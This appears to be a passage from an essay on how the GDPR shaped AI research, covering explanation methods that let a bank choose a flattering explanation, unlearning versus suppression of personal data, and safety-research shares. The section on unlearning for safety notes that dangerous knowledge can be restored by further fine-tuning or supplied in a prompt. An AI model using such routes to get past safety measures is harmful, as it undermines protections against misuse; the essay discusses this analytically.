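The explanation methods researchers developed often don't provide what people want from the law. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative from adversarial situations. A company that builds a tool to detect skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to understand its mistakes. A bank that has refused someone a loan has no such reason to be helpful, because the applicant might use the explanation to challenge the decision.

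This matters because there are usually many defensible explanations for the same decision, and the bank can choose between them. SHAP, a popular explanation method, works by comparing the applicant with a reference group. For a simple model that adds up weighted inputs, one version of the method gives

contribution of input *j* = *w*ⱼ × (applicant's value of *j* − average value of *j* in the reference group)

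where *w*ⱼ is the weight that the model gives to the input. Suppose a bank's credit score is the applicant's income in thousands of euros, minus 10 points for each missed payment. An applicant earns 30,000 euros and has missed two payments:

| Reference group | Average income | Average missed payments | Contribution of income | Contribution of missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50,000 euros | 1 | −20 | −10 |
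| Low-income applicants | 32,000 euros | 1 | −2 | −10 |

A bank can correctly tell a rejected applicant either that her income counted most against her or that her missed payments did, depending on which reference group it compares her with. If it would rather not admit to turning away poor people, it can choose the group that makes missed payments the main factor.

The numbers are invented, but Bordt and colleagues found similar problems with real datasets. Four methods gave clearly different explanations of the same prediction about one person. SHAP gave a lot of weight to the first of 12 inputs, while another method picked out the ninth. On a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. The most worrying case was a breast cancer classifier with 96 per cent accuracy. Its SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart from those for the same classifier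 trained on random labels.

An outside examiner could check the explanations only by running the bank's model. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can do this should ignore the explanations and test the model directly for discrimination. This seems right for discrimination, which only shows up across many decisions.

The argument is less convincing for an individual applicant. If the bank tells her that two missed payments counted against her, and she has never missed one, she can have the error corrected without knowing whether another explanation would have been equally good. Regulators could also limit the bank's choice by specifying the explanation method and the reference group, but the bank could still choose between equally accurate models. Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model that agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, and the explanations could differ even where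 the predictions were the same.

State and colleagues showed lawyers and legal scholars several kinds of explanation for a credit decision, produced by standard methods, and collected nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and said they lacked information, and the study couldn't establish that any one method complied with the GDPR. The sample is very small, but the findings suggest that researchers spent years developing methods for a legal requirement without knowing what would satisfy it.

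This research can still reduce risk, even if it doesn't give rejected applicants what they wanted. Bordt and colleagues accept that the same methods are useful for finding faults in models and for scientific research, where nobody has a reason to pick a misleading explanation. A developer who discovers that a medical model relies on a hospital's label in the corner of a scan can fix the model before it harms anyone.

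### Why deletion may not keep a secret

Unlearning has a different problem. Bogen and colleagues show that *removing* data from a model's training does not guarantee *suppressing* information in its outputs, or vice versa.

A model retrained without a particular phone number might still produce that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. If a company deleted one patient's records, its model might still predict her illness from similar patients when given a few details about her. Bogen and colleagues also give the example of an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, which can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because the training data include people's own photographs of the character.

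A company can suppress a phone number by training a model not to reveal it, or by putting a filter between the model and its users, but the number may remain in the model. A filter might even need to keep a copy of the number to recognise it. Deciding what to remove is also hard. If someone asks a company to delete all pictures of her, it isn't obvious whether that includes family photographs, or a stranger's holiday picture that shows her walking past.

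How much this matters depends on why a person wants her data deleted. If she objects only to a company using it without consent, removing it and retraining may be enough, even if the model can still make guesses about her. If she wants to stop others from finding something out, she may need suppression. In a 2019 case about Google, the EU's highest court accepted that a search engine could comply by hiding results from users in EU countries, without removing them worldwide.

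Bogen and colleagues don't expect unlearning to deliver full compliance, but they think judges and regulators could accept reasonable efforts. That is probably the sensible policy, but it weakens the demand for research, because a company that can satisfy a regulator with occasional retraining and a decent filter has less reason to pay for a better method.

### Unlearning for safety

Researchers have since tried to use unlearning to make models safer. They might train a language model to forget how to make a biological weapon, then test it with multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. If this worked, research that began partly with privacy would have produced a defence against one of the risks that frontier safety researchers worry about most.

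Unlearning has so far worked only in part. Bogen and colleagues cite research in which further training on harmless, unrelated material restored dangerous knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned. Users can also supply the missing information in the prompt and have the model reason about it. And a model that knows school chemistry can work out the formulas of some toxic molecules, but removing school chemistry would make it much less useful.

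Even imperfect unlearning could add to the protection that filters and monitoring provide when a company keeps a model on its own servers, where an attacker can't freely retrain it. It helps much less with open models.

The GDPR may not deserve much credit for this work. Bogen and colleagues observe that most unlearning methods for generative AI suppress outputs, and resemble alignment training more than they resemble the original methods for deleting data. Researchers might well have developed these methods without the GDPR and called them something else.

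### One law and two safety shares

The GDPR could have raised the share of AI research that counts as safety work under a broad definition without changing the share under a frontier definition. Research on explaining credit decisions counts only under the broad definition. Research on unlearning to fulfil deletion requests probably counts under neither, while research on unlearning dangerous knowledge usually counts under both.

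Suppose researchers would have published 200,000 AI papers in a year without the law, including 4,000 safety papers on the broad definition, of which 800 also meet the frontier definition. The law then leads to another 1,000 papers on explanations and 400 on unlearning:

| | Broad share | Frontier share |
|---|---|---|
| Without the law | 2.0% | 0.40% |
| With the law, if all 400 unlearning papers are about personal data | 2.5% | 0.40% |
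| With the law, if 100 of the 400 are about dangerous knowledge | 2.5% | 0.45% |

If all 400 unlearning papers are about personal data, supporters of regulation could cite the 1,400 papers as evidence that the law had raised safety's share by a quarter, while critics who use the frontier definition could cite the same papers as evidence that it had done nothing for safety.

The numbers are invented. The figure of 1,000 extra papers a year on explanations may be far too high, since Silva and Oduro found only 31 in six years on explanations for people affected by a decision. But much of the research that the GDPR encouraged could be in their reliability class, as could a great deal of research that it didn't encourage.
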